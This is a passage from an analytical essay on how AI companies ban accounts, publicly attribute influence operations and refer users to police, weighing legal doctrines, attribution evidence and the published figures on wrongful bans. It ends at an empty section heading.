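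The constitutional vocabulary also has critics. *Against Digital Constitutionalism* traces its appeal to a fear that private technological power is eroding constitutional protections. Even if that fear is reasonable, the remedy can be inadequate, because a company might adopt an appeals board and a charter of users' rights while keeping the power to rewrite both.

### How AI services differ from social media

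Klonick and Suzor developed these ideas for social media, where much of the disputed material is public. Outsiders can often compare a post that a platform removed with similar posts that stayed up, and complain of bias, but they cannot do this with private chatbot conversations. A chatbot ban restricts speech less than a social media suspension does, because the user keeps every public outlet for their opinions. But the company has to read private writing to enforce its rules, and outsiders are far less likely to notice when it enforces them badly.

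Losing access can also stop a person's work. O'Handley complained that his suspension from social media prevented him from working as an influencer. With AI, a ban can also harm people who never used the banned account. If a developer has built a product on one company's model, a ban may shut down the product for every customer until the developer can adapt it to another model.

The harm from malicious AI use usually happens outside the AI company's own service, since malicious users seldom confine themselves to one platform, as OpenAI observes. A social media company can see a network of fake accounts deceiving people on its own service, but an AI company often has to infer the deception from the users' preparations. Many of an AI company's bans are therefore preventive, which is a reason either to demand better evidence or to keep the consequences milder.

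### The same case can pass as a ban and fail as an accusation

The three questions can have different answers for the same action, as with OpenAI's ban on the Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute. The ban does well on consent, because the operators had accepted the terms of use and most users would support a rule against covert propaganda. It does less well on procedure, because OpenAI was both investigator and judge, although the company could restore an account if it discovered a mistake. The results were probably modest, since operators can open new accounts or switch models.

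Consent is a weaker justification for the public report, because people associated with the institute may never have agreed to anything. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that it was unsure of their role. But unless it asked for their side first, they had no chance to answer before publication, and OpenAI can't restore their reputations as easily as it can restore an account.

The report's accusation may well achieve more than the ban, because it can warn editors, readers and other platforms about an operation that will outlast its ChatGPT accounts. Someone who cares mainly about results could therefore prefer the accusation, while someone who cares mainly about consent and procedure would prefer the ban.

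An accusation does not always need a stronger justification than a ban. A report that refers to a hacking group by a code name and identifies no individual may harm no innocent person. If a ban on every linked account, like the one against the Russian drone developers, cuts off an innocent colleague, it is harder to defend than that report.

### When private enforcement counts as government action

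Under the state action doctrine, the US Constitution restrains a private company only when the law treats the company's conduct as the government's own. The Ninth Circuit applied a two-step test to O'Handley's suspension from Twitter, asking first whether the company had exercised a state-created right or enforced a state-imposed rule, and then whether it could fairly be called a state actor.

O'Handley lost at the first step because Twitter had enforced its own rules. The court discussed the second anyway. There are four ways to show that a company is a state actor:

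- *Public function:* the company performs a task that has traditionally belonged exclusively to government.
- *State compulsion:* the government makes it act.
- *Nexus:* officials run the organisation in practice, or their threats or inducements are so strong that its decision is really theirs.
- *Joint action:* the company and officials conspire to violate someone's rights or become deeply intertwined in the decision.

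O'Handley relied on the last two. A California election office had flagged one of his posts through a portal that Twitter had opened to officials in at least 38 states. The office boasted that Facebook and Twitter had promptly removed 98% of the nearly 300 posts it flagged. The judges rejected his argument because Twitter's staff had read the posts and decided under Twitter's own policy whether to remove them.

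The judges relied on an earlier case that is closer to what AI companies do. The power company PG&E worked with a government narcotics task force to investigate an employee undercover, then excluded him from its plant. The court found no joint action, because the task force had shared information but had taken no part in the decision to exclude him. The same court did find joint action in a case where Las Vegas police trained casino guards and authorised them to issue citations with the force of law.

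This line is reasonably clear, but it gives users little protection. One would expect a 98% removal rate whether the company checked every tip carefully and found almost all of them sound or approved tips with hardly a glance. Under the doctrine, the test is whether the company made the decision itself, even if it decided badly.

### When official pressure becomes coercion

Officials may try to persuade a company to act against someone's speech, but the First Amendment forbids them to coerce the company. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, told an insurer it could avoid liability for unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. In May 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the association had plausibly alleged coercion.

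The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists four factors that guide courts in judging coercion: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive. The Supreme Court also made clear that an inducement can be coercive, so a regulator who offers to overlook a violation may be as coercive as one who threatens a fine.

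An AI company that receives such a demand would be in the insurer's position, and the user it bans would be in the NRA's. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, and foreigners abroad generally cannot invoke it. These cases matter most when officials want a company to act against political material from people in the United States, which an investigator might mistake for a foreign influence operation.

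Users also have to prove that the pressure caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed their request for an injunction because they lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue, and did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone. The plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk that a particular official's pressure would soon lead a particular platform to restrict one of them. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts, and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 content before the communications in question.

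Even a plaintiff who overcomes this obstacle may recover nothing, because qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The Supreme Court had left open whether Vullo had this immunity. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, that court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* (2025) that she did, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). The Supreme Court declined in February 2026 to hear the case again.

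Plaintiffs with more direct evidence have done better. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi* describes a lawsuit over a Facebook group and an iPhone app that shared information about US immigration officers. In April 2026 a federal judge in Chicago found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment when they demanded that both be removed and hinted at prosecution. The *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars them from taking formal or informal steps to "demand or pressure" Facebook to suppress the group. In August the judge refused to dismiss the case, which is still in progress.

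It is less clear when a user should be able to sue the company that gave in. A coerced company is partly a victim, and a court that treated it as an arm of government could restrict the company's right to choose what it publishes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that courts should hold a pressured platform liable only if the government replaced the platform's editorial policy with its own, the platform willingly gave up control over the user's speech, and the user has no remedy against the government. The last condition could matter in practice, given how Vullo's case ended.

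### Acting on a government tip

Suppose an intelligence agency tells an AI company that 12 accounts belong to an influence operation. The company's investigators examine them, find that seven broke its rules, ban those and leave the other five. This is almost certainly private enforcement. A March 2026 settlement of the lawsuit behind *Murthy* also distinguishes sharing information from making threats. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, it bars three federal health and security agencies from threatening five named social media platforms, but lets them provide information that the companies are "free to use as they wish".

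The answer could change if the agency hinted that a contract depended on all 12 bans, or if its officers helped make the decision. The agency's power over the company matters too. The California office that flagged O'Handley's post had no power to punish Twitter. In *Vullo*, the justices observed that people feel less free to ignore an official with direct authority over them. A polite request from an agency that can investigate an AI company may therefore imply a threat that the same words from an election office would not.

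The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and ordinarily does not apply to a search that a company carries out voluntarily. However, if the government asks a company to search a user's conversations, the company may be acting as the government's "instrument or agent" (Congressional Research Service, 2022). In that case the amendment applies, and courts may exclude the evidence from a trial. In *United States v. Ackerman*, as summarised by Midpage, a federal appeals court treated NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child abuse images, as a government entity or agent, partly because of its statutory duties and public funding. NCMEC had therefore conducted a search when one of its analysts opened a suspect's email.

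Laws that require companies to report users could blur the line further. Park (2025) examines a bill that would have made online services report drug crimes to the government and forbidden them to remain deliberately blind to violations. Park argues that it would encourage large-scale automated searches for crimes that depend heavily on context. The same concern would apply to a duty to report malicious AI use, which depends as heavily on context.

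A company that receives a tip from officials should therefore be free to refuse it, gather its own evidence and apply its own rule. It should also keep a record of what the officials asked for. *Murthy* requires a user to trace a ban to a particular official, and a user who never learns about the tip has little chance of doing so, even if the pressure was improper.

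## How sure must a company be before it names someone or tells the authorities?

Publicly accusing someone always requires better evidence than banning them, because an accusation is harder to undo. A police visit is also harder to undo than a ban, but reporting someone to the authorities does not always require better evidence, because a company that waits for proof of a planned killing may report it too late.

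### How investigators decide who is behind an account

To work out who is behind an account, investigators use the same technical, behavioural and linguistic traces that link accounts to one another, and open-source evidence, which anyone can look up.

This evidence is often better at disproving a user's claimed identity than at establishing the real one. Someone using the name "Ervin B. Hoskins" claimed to be an American freelance writer while promoting articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Instagram's transparency information placed the account in Iran, and X's showed a connection through a "West Asia android app". Hoskins was very probably not an American freelancer, but the location data don't show who wrote the articles or who paid for them. Similarly, the supposed Hong Kong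 consultants who wrote to US officials prompted ChatGPT in simplified Chinese characters, although people in Hong Kong typically use traditional ones.

Some of these signs are easy to fake. In 2018, malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained forged traces of a North Korean hacking group, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. AI makes it easier for people to hide their native language, since a model can write fluent English for someone who speaks none. An AI company has an advantage because it sees the prompt as well as the output. Months of internal paperwork are also much harder to fake than a language setting.

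Outsiders may also plant evidence to get someone else banned. The user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement described filing thousands of false reports against a dissident's social media posts and sometimes backing such reports with AI-generated screenshots. An AI company that receives a tip about a political activist should therefore ask who sent it and what they stand to gain.

Investigators need to convey how sure they are of their conclusions. American intelligence agencies define "likely" as a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. Analysts separately rate their confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of their sources. OpenAI uses similar words without assigning them probabilities. It judged that the accounts promoting the International Burke Institute "very likely" originated in Russia. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes accounts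 as "potentially affiliated" with a Chinese operation, without indicating whether that means 20% or 60%.

### A country is not a government

People who run an operation from Russia may not work for the Russian government, and connection data rarely reveal who directs or pays them. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes activity that originated in Russia and involved Hoskins and six other fake journalists. OpenAI thought the people behind it resembled a marketing company running a campaign for hire, but it did not identify a company or a client.

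| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts worked together | Shared payments, devices or unpublished text | Separate customers of one agency |
| The operators were in a certain country | Connections, language, working hours | Emigrants, or deliberate imitation |
| They worked for a certain organisation | Internal reports, salaries, instructions | An impostor, a competitor or a researcher |
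| A government directed the organisation | Orders, funding, officials in charge | A private client, or volunteers |
| A named person took part | Payment or identity records, corroborated elsewhere | A stolen account or a borrowed name |

Uncertainty accumulates when each claim depends on the one before. Suppose a company is 95% sure that some accounts operated from Russia. If they did, it is 80% sure that they worked for the state, and if that is also true, it is 70% sure which agency directed them. The probability that all three claims are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53%. If the company publicly named the agency, it would be almost as likely to be wrong as right, even though it was fairly confident at each step.

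### The user linked to Chinese law enforcement

OpenAI's February 2026 case about the campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, contains several claims of very different strength.

The best-supported claim is that the user had inside knowledge. In mid-October 2025 the user's plan listed immigration, living costs, Takaichi's alleged far-right leanings and American tariffs as lines of attack. In late October new accounts began posting memes about her supposed far-right connections and about the tariffs. They used a rare hashtag, meaning "right-wing symbiont", that also appeared in the user's status report. The plan predates these posts, so it can't be an outsider's description of them.

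Other matches are weaker evidence. The user described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI found those exact words in the logo of a site it had exposed in 2024 as part of Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. The user also described faking the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported on fake obituaries for Jie in October 2023. These matches suggest the user's account was accurate, but anyone who followed Chinese propaganda closely could have known about the website and the obituaries.

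The connection to law enforcement is harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't explain how it tied this person to the police, though it does provide context. The status updates described public security officers arresting and questioning a woman over a post about Taiwan. Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and US prosecutors had accused Chinese officers of a similar campaign. But "associated with" could describe an officer or a contractor. Chinese police buy such services from private firms, as leaked files from the contractor I-Soon showed in 2024.

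OpenAI relied largely on one user's reports to estimate the scale of the effort. The user claimed that 300 operators were at work in their province and referred to equivalent teams elsewhere, so OpenAI inferred a staff of at least hundreds across China. Some details make the reports more believable. One update recorded that fewer than 150 of over 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received more than 300 shares or comments, which someone who only wanted to impress a superior would probably have left out. Other claims are nearly impossible to check, such as one that operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. OpenAI acknowledges that it "cannot prove or disprove all the user's claims".

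It therefore seems close to certain that the campaign existed and that the user had a role inside it. The police connection seems probable. The campaign could plausibly have been national, but that claim depends heavily on a single source. OpenAI didn't name the user, a province or a police bureau, so even if it was wrong about some of these points, few innocent people would suffer.

### The researchers who did not know their employer

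OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, posed a greater risk to innocent people because it named an organisation with real employees, the Social Research Center. The center presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. OpenAI called the operation Dark Clark and concluded that people in Russia ran the center through a fake persona, Mia Clark.

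The evidence for Russian control came mainly from the operators' own administrative work. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These reports discussed wage scales, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to think that the operators controlled the center and were not just employees or observers (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026). The operators also wrote mainly in Russian and appeared to be based in Russia. Together, this evidence makes a good case for Russian control, although OpenAI wrote only that it was likely.

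The evidence about who was behind the operators is much weaker. OpenAI suspected a connection with Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the business of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) recounts that they also claimed credit for stunts that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. However, OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their boasts are poor evidence of a connection. A competitor might also have been just as curious about Politology as an employee.

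OpenAI did not claim that the two organisations were the same, and it named no Russian agency, but commentators can easily go further. Lautman's headline adds that Prigozhin's network is "Now Reportedly Run by the SVR", Russia's foreign intelligence service. This claim comes from a separate investigation of leaked documents. Lautman distinguishes it from OpenAI's findings in her text, but people who read only the headline may believe that OpenAI caught the SVR. In July another investigation had found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude, but it did not establish whether those accounts belonged to Dark Clark. OpenAI could presumably check this against its payment records.

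The center's staff in Latin America were real people who produced most of its original content, and OpenAI identified more than 60 articles. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI said the evidence suggested the staff had "no idea" they were working for a Russian operation and had done their research "in good faith". OpenAI was right to put this in the report, but an employer who searches for the center's name will find the words "Russian operation" before any explanation of who knew what. OpenAI also shared information about the case with authorities, which might lead police to question people who had only answered a job advertisement.

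The International Burke Institute also harmed innocent people by using their names. Its website listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama as contributors, and one listed author learned of it only when Fortune (2026) contacted her. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that experts at her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, had never agreed to appear there either. These people can truthfully deny any involvement with the institute. The researchers in Latin America are in a harder position because they did the work and accepted the salaries, so genuine pay records could look like evidence against them.

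OpenAI's decision to name the center was defensible because, without the name, editors could not have checked whether they had published its material, and the staff might never have learned who employed them. OpenAI could have warned the staff before publication, though any of them might have innocently forwarded the warning to Mia Clark.

### What a wrongly named person can do

The cheapest remedy is to ask the company for a correction, though American law generally can't force a publisher to print one.

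A defamation suit is a much bigger undertaking. In the United States, a private person must generally prove that the company published a false and damaging statement about them and was at least negligent. A public figure must prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a report names only an organisation, an employee must also show that readers would think the accusation was about them personally. OpenAI's statement that the center's staff were unaware would make this very hard.

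Cautious wording also protects the company. If the company writes that someone "likely" worked for a foreign government, the person can't refute the claim just by proving that they didn't, because it can answer that its evidence pointed that way at the time. That evidence is in the company's logs, which a plaintiff can usually see only if the lawsuit gets far enough for a court to order disclosure.

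Data protection law offers another means of redress. In the European Union, a person can ask what data a company holds about them, demand correction of inaccurate data, complain to a regulator free of charge and claim compensation for damage. But EU countries must provide exemptions for journalism and other protected expression where needed, and a company may argue that an attribution is a judgement, not a factual record open to correction.

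Legal remedies are harder to use across borders. Argentina, Ecuador and Peru have data protection laws, but their regulators may have little leverage over a company in San Francisco. A researcher in Lima could win a defamation suit at home, but an American court might refuse to enforce the judgment. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, the court may enforce it only if Peruvian law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or if the researcher would also have won under American law. If the researcher sues in California instead, the deadline is normally one year, and a plaintiff who loses early may have to pay the company's legal fees. A lawsuit is therefore hardly a realistic option for most people of ordinary means.

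### What American law lets a company tell the police

The Stored Communications Act restricts what communication and computing services may disclose about their customers. Congress passed it in 1986 with email and outsourced data processing in mind. Courts have not settled how far it covers conversations with a chatbot, so a cautious company will assume that they are covered.

Under 18 U.S.C. 2702, a covered provider may not disclose the contents of communications unless an exception applies. The most important exception here allows disclosure to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Others allow disclosure with the user's consent, or where necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. A provider may also tell police about contents that appear to concern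 a crime if it came across them inadvertently, but inadvertence is hard to claim for messages that a classifier was built to find.

A provider may legally share customer records, such as names and connection logs, with almost any private party, but it needs an exception to volunteer them to the government. Sending a suspected scammer's details to a competitor is therefore easier than sending them to the FBI.

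A romance scam will rarely count as an emergency, so a company that wants to report one must rely on consent or the need to protect its own rights and property, or wait for a warrant or other legal demand. The Act also defines a governmental entity as an American one, so its emergency exception does not clearly cover sending a user's messages directly to foreign police, such as those in Canada. A company can ask an American agency to pass on a warning, but this takes time.

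These exceptions permit disclosure without requiring it. Federal law does require providers to report child sexual abuse material they know about, and that duty led to the search in *United States v. Ackerman*. AOL's filter had matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL forwarded the whole email to NCMEC, the clearinghouse that the court treated as part of the government, and an analyst there looked at all four. The Fourth Amendment allows the government to repeat a private company's search but not to expand it without a warrant, and the analyst had seen more than AOL had. (The appeals court later let prosecutors use the evidence anyway, because the investigators had acted in good faith.)

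The *Ackerman* ruling was about the clearinghouse and did not make AOL an agent of the government. To decide whether a company is one, courts usually ask whether officials encouraged or accepted the search and whether the company had its own reasons for it. An AI company that enforces its own rules has such reasons. *Ackerman* also suggests that if a company's staff have read 20 alarming messages, they should send only those 20 and let police seek a warrant for the 2,000 they haven't read.

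### The account that OpenAI did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia over conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, some employees thought the messages pointed to real-world violence and urged the company to alert police. OpenAI decided not to. On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide.

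OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, 1News (2026) reported. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police to the shooter's account in June, according to DW.

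In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning" the previous June. They may have been right that nothing was imminent, since the attack came eight months later. If so, the reviewers applied the test properly, and the fault was in the test itself, which excluded a dangerous person with no immediate plan.

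O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, means or time. She said it would refer the same account if it discovered it today. She also wrote that OpenAI had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", which seems to be before the attack. If the new criteria were in use before the attack, reviewing old bans might have led to a referral in time. The ban had also not kept the user away, and OpenAI found a second account only after the attacker's name became public.

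British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 21 September over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, the province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to contact police (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). No court has ruled on this allegation. The province also claims that "one telephone call" to police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but it depends on what officers could lawfully have done about chatbot conversations by a teenager aged 18 or younger. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), so the public can't yet judge how alarming the messages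 were.

Reporting a user to the authorities does more good than harm on average when the probability of being right is above H / (H + B), where B is the good that a correct report does and H is the harm that a mistaken one does. If preventing an attack does 99 times as much good as a needless police visit does harm, the company should report a user who has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If police could prevent only one attack in ten, B falls to 9.9 times H and the threshold rises to about 9%. Publicly naming a person requires much more certainty, because a name often adds little to a report that already describes the operation, while a mistake can ruin a career. If the harm of a false accusation is ten times the benefit of a true one, the company should be at least 91% sure.

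The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a referral over possible violence can reasonably require much weaker evidence than a public accusation. Police can also investigate a tip before they act on it, whereas readers can rarely check an accusation. But at a threshold of 1%, 99 of every 100 borderline users whom a company reported would be harmless. Some would be novelists or people in distress, and a visit from armed police can be dangerous. People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

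CIPPIC objects to companies choosing their own thresholds at all, and points out that the law requires banks to report suspicious transactions. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a violent sentence may be a plan, a joke or part of a story, whereas a payment leaves a fairly standard record. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to have crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more.

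OpenAI has no comparable public threshold for referring influence operations, although it shared both of its October cases with authorities. For violence, O'Leary promised continued work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". The most useful figures would be the number of users OpenAI refers each year and the share whom police found to be a real danger.

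## How many bans are mistakes, and how are they corrected?

A company can reverse a ban more easily than an accusation, but only if someone discovers that the ban was wrong. Outsiders don't know how often AI companies ban people by mistake, and the companies may not know either. Anthropic publishes the most useful figures. In the second half of 2024, it banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans (Anthropic, 2025). By the first half of 2026, bans and appeals had each grown roughly tenfold, while reversals had grown 28-fold.

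The table shows the overturn rate (the share of appeals that end with the ban reversed) and compares reversals with all bans.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Overturn rate | Overturns as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
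| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither the 0.37% nor the 10.6% is the error rate, which is the share of all bans imposed on people who had not broken the rules. A defender of Anthropic could still quote the lower figure, and a critic the higher one.

### Why neither percentage is the error rate

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Many of the users who didn't appeal had surely broken the rules, since someone who runs 50 fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal a ban on one of them. Others may have been innocent people who rarely used Claude, missed the email or expected to lose. Using 0.37% as the error rate assumes that everyone who didn't appeal was guilty. Using 10.6% leaves them out, so it would be accurate only if the people who appeal were typical of everyone Anthropic bans. They probably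 aren't, because a person who has done nothing wrong has more reason to appeal.

Reviewers also make mistakes. They may uphold a wrong ban because they read the same ambiguous messages that the detector misclassified, or reverse a correct one because a scammer lies convincingly.

If reviewers never reinstate a guilty user, the number of wrong bans is:

overturns ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

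Anthropic's totals for the first half of 2026 are consistent with very different numbers of wrong bans. If half of all wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of them won, the 42,000 reversals would imply 105,000 wrong bans, or 0.9% of all bans. If only a tenth appealed and half of those won, there would have been 840,000 wrong bans, or 7.4%.

The totals also mix very different violations. Someone who opens an account from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has broken a rule but may be harmless. The error rate could therefore be low across all bans but high among people banned as suspected scammers or hackers.

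Even the trend in bans is uncertain, because Anthropic's description of them changed. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) said its bans were for violations of its usage policy. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added violations of its consumer terms, commercial terms and supported-region policy to the description. It did not explain whether it had started to count more kinds of bans or was only describing the same ones more fully.

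The overturn rate roughly tripled between the last two periods. Anthropic may have become less careful as it banned eight times as many accounts, its reviewers may have become more thorough or more lenient, or it may have issued more bans that users can put right afterwards. For example, someone who loses an account for not proving their identity could get it back by sending a passport, but Anthropic does not say whether it would count that as an overturn. The number of people wrongly banned very probably rose in any case, because even at a constant true error rate, eight times as many bans would mean eight times as many mistakes.

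A company could estimate its error rate by drawing a random sample of bans, including bans that nobody appealed, and asking new reviewers to judge them without seeing the original decision. No AI company has published such an estimate.

### What other companies publish

OpenAI publishes no worldwide totals comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports, including 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. Google does not appear to publish such figures for Gemini either.

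European rules require online services to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to European Commission guidance. This has not yet produced a clear error rate for chatbot bans. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI addressed error by noting that a new moderation model had scored 42% better than the previous one on an internal test. That figure doesn't show how often either model is wrong, and it concerned GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build, not account bans. OpenAI also counts some warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so treating every suspension as a lost account would overstate how many people it had locked out.

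Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai. Its overview states that the classifiers are versions of Claude but gives no error rate for them.

Social media companies and online shops publish far more, and they reverse a larger share of the decisions that users challenge. The European Commission counted 165 million appealed decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act, and the companies reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 across the largest services that disclosed outcomes.

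Most of the European decisions concern posts and product listings rather than whole accounts, and the reversal rates range from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN, so the comparison does not show that Anthropic is three or four times as accurate. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing available to "a self-graded error rate", but a company can lower it just by rejecting more appeals.

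Outside reviewers could in principle provide a better measure. According to Maynard, independent dispute bodies decided 85.5% of 7,770 cases against the platforms in the same half-year. But people who go that far are even less typical than those who file an ordinary appeal, and the reviewers often lack evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms don't supply the content it needs to review the decision. When a platform loses because it sent nothing, the result doesn't show that the suspension was wrong.

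### Rare offenders among many users

Even when a detector is very accurate, most of the bans it leads to can be mistaken if malicious users are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts, which is 90,000. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99.9 million, which is 99,900. If the company bans every flagged account, only about 47% of its 189,900 bans are correct.

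Because there are 999 honest users for every malicious one, more than half of the people the company banned would be innocent, even though it could truthfully say that it leaves 99.9% of honest users alone.

Reducing wrong flags would improve the accuracy of bans far more than catching more offenders. If the detector found all 100,000 malicious accounts, the share of correct bans would rise only to 50%. If it wrongly flagged 0.001% of innocent accounts, it would flag 999 of them, and about 99% of bans would be correct.

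Human review can also reduce mistaken bans. Suppose that staff check all 189,900 flags from the first detector, confirm 95% of the malicious accounts and clear 90% of the innocent ones. The company then bans 85,500 malicious accounts but still bans 9,990 innocent ones, so about 90% of its bans are right. This review takes a lot of labour, and it works only if reviewers judge each case independently, because those who usually trust the detector will mostly repeat its mistakes.

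The same detector does much better on accounts that investigators have good reason to suspect. If half of 1,000 such accounts were malicious, it would on average flag 450 malicious accounts and fewer than one innocent one. The published investigations, which often start from a tip or an earlier case, may therefore be very reliable even if a company's automatic bans are not.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones may be more favourable. If many of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned belonged to people who register accounts in bulk, malicious accounts were much more common among new registrations than one in a thousand, and detectors of the same accuracy would have made fewer mistaken bans for each correct one.

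### One mistake, many accounts

Investigators who link accounts by a shared trait can repeat one mistake across many accounts. Suppose a scam ring's 20 accounts all connect through one VPN address, which 5,000 honest customers also use. If the company bans everyone at that address, it removes the ring, but more than 99% of its bans are wrong. If it bans only those who also share the ring's payment pattern, which one in 1,000 of the honest customers does, it removes the ring's 20 accounts and wrongly bans about five customers.

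Companies may also ban a whole organisation at once. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that had more than 60 Claude accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), an email cited the usage policy without specifying a rule, and staff lost the conversation histories and software connections they used daily. Belo regained access after 15 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that the ban was explained as a false positive.

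The cause of the suspension is not public. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes it to automated enforcement. That may be right, but the entry is an AI-generated summary, not confirmation from Anthropic.

Banning whole organisations makes their honest members much more likely to lose access by mistake. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts, its errors are independent, and one flag is enough to suspend a firm. An honest firm with 60 accounts then has about a 5.8% chance of losing all of them, so each employee is about 58 times as likely to lose access as someone with a personal account. An organisation-wide ban makes sense for a front company whose staff all work on the same fraud. For an ordinary business, the AI company could suspend the flagged account first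 and then check the others for signs of abuse.

Sometimes a company identifies the shared trait correctly but misjudges the people who have it. In February 2026 Google restricted users of Antigravity, its AI coding platform, who had connected it to outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. VentureBeat reported that Google regarded this as malicious use that overloaded the service for other customers. Some users claimed to have lost access to their Google accounts. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user compared the use of outside tools with reading Gmail in another company's email program.

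Google staff then announced in the thread a "system-wide automated unban". According to PiunikaWeb (2026), on 27 February the company let everyone it had restricted for using outside tools return, although an executive had earlier suggested that only "eligible" users would. Google kept the rule and named the prohibited tools in its FAQ. Most of these users had probably broken the rule, so the bans were correct in that sense. But connecting an unapproved tool to a paid subscription is far less serious than fraud or hacking, and the rule had been unclear to at least some of them. An error rate that counted only mistakes of fact would not include such bans.

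### The mistaken suspensions of 5 June 2026

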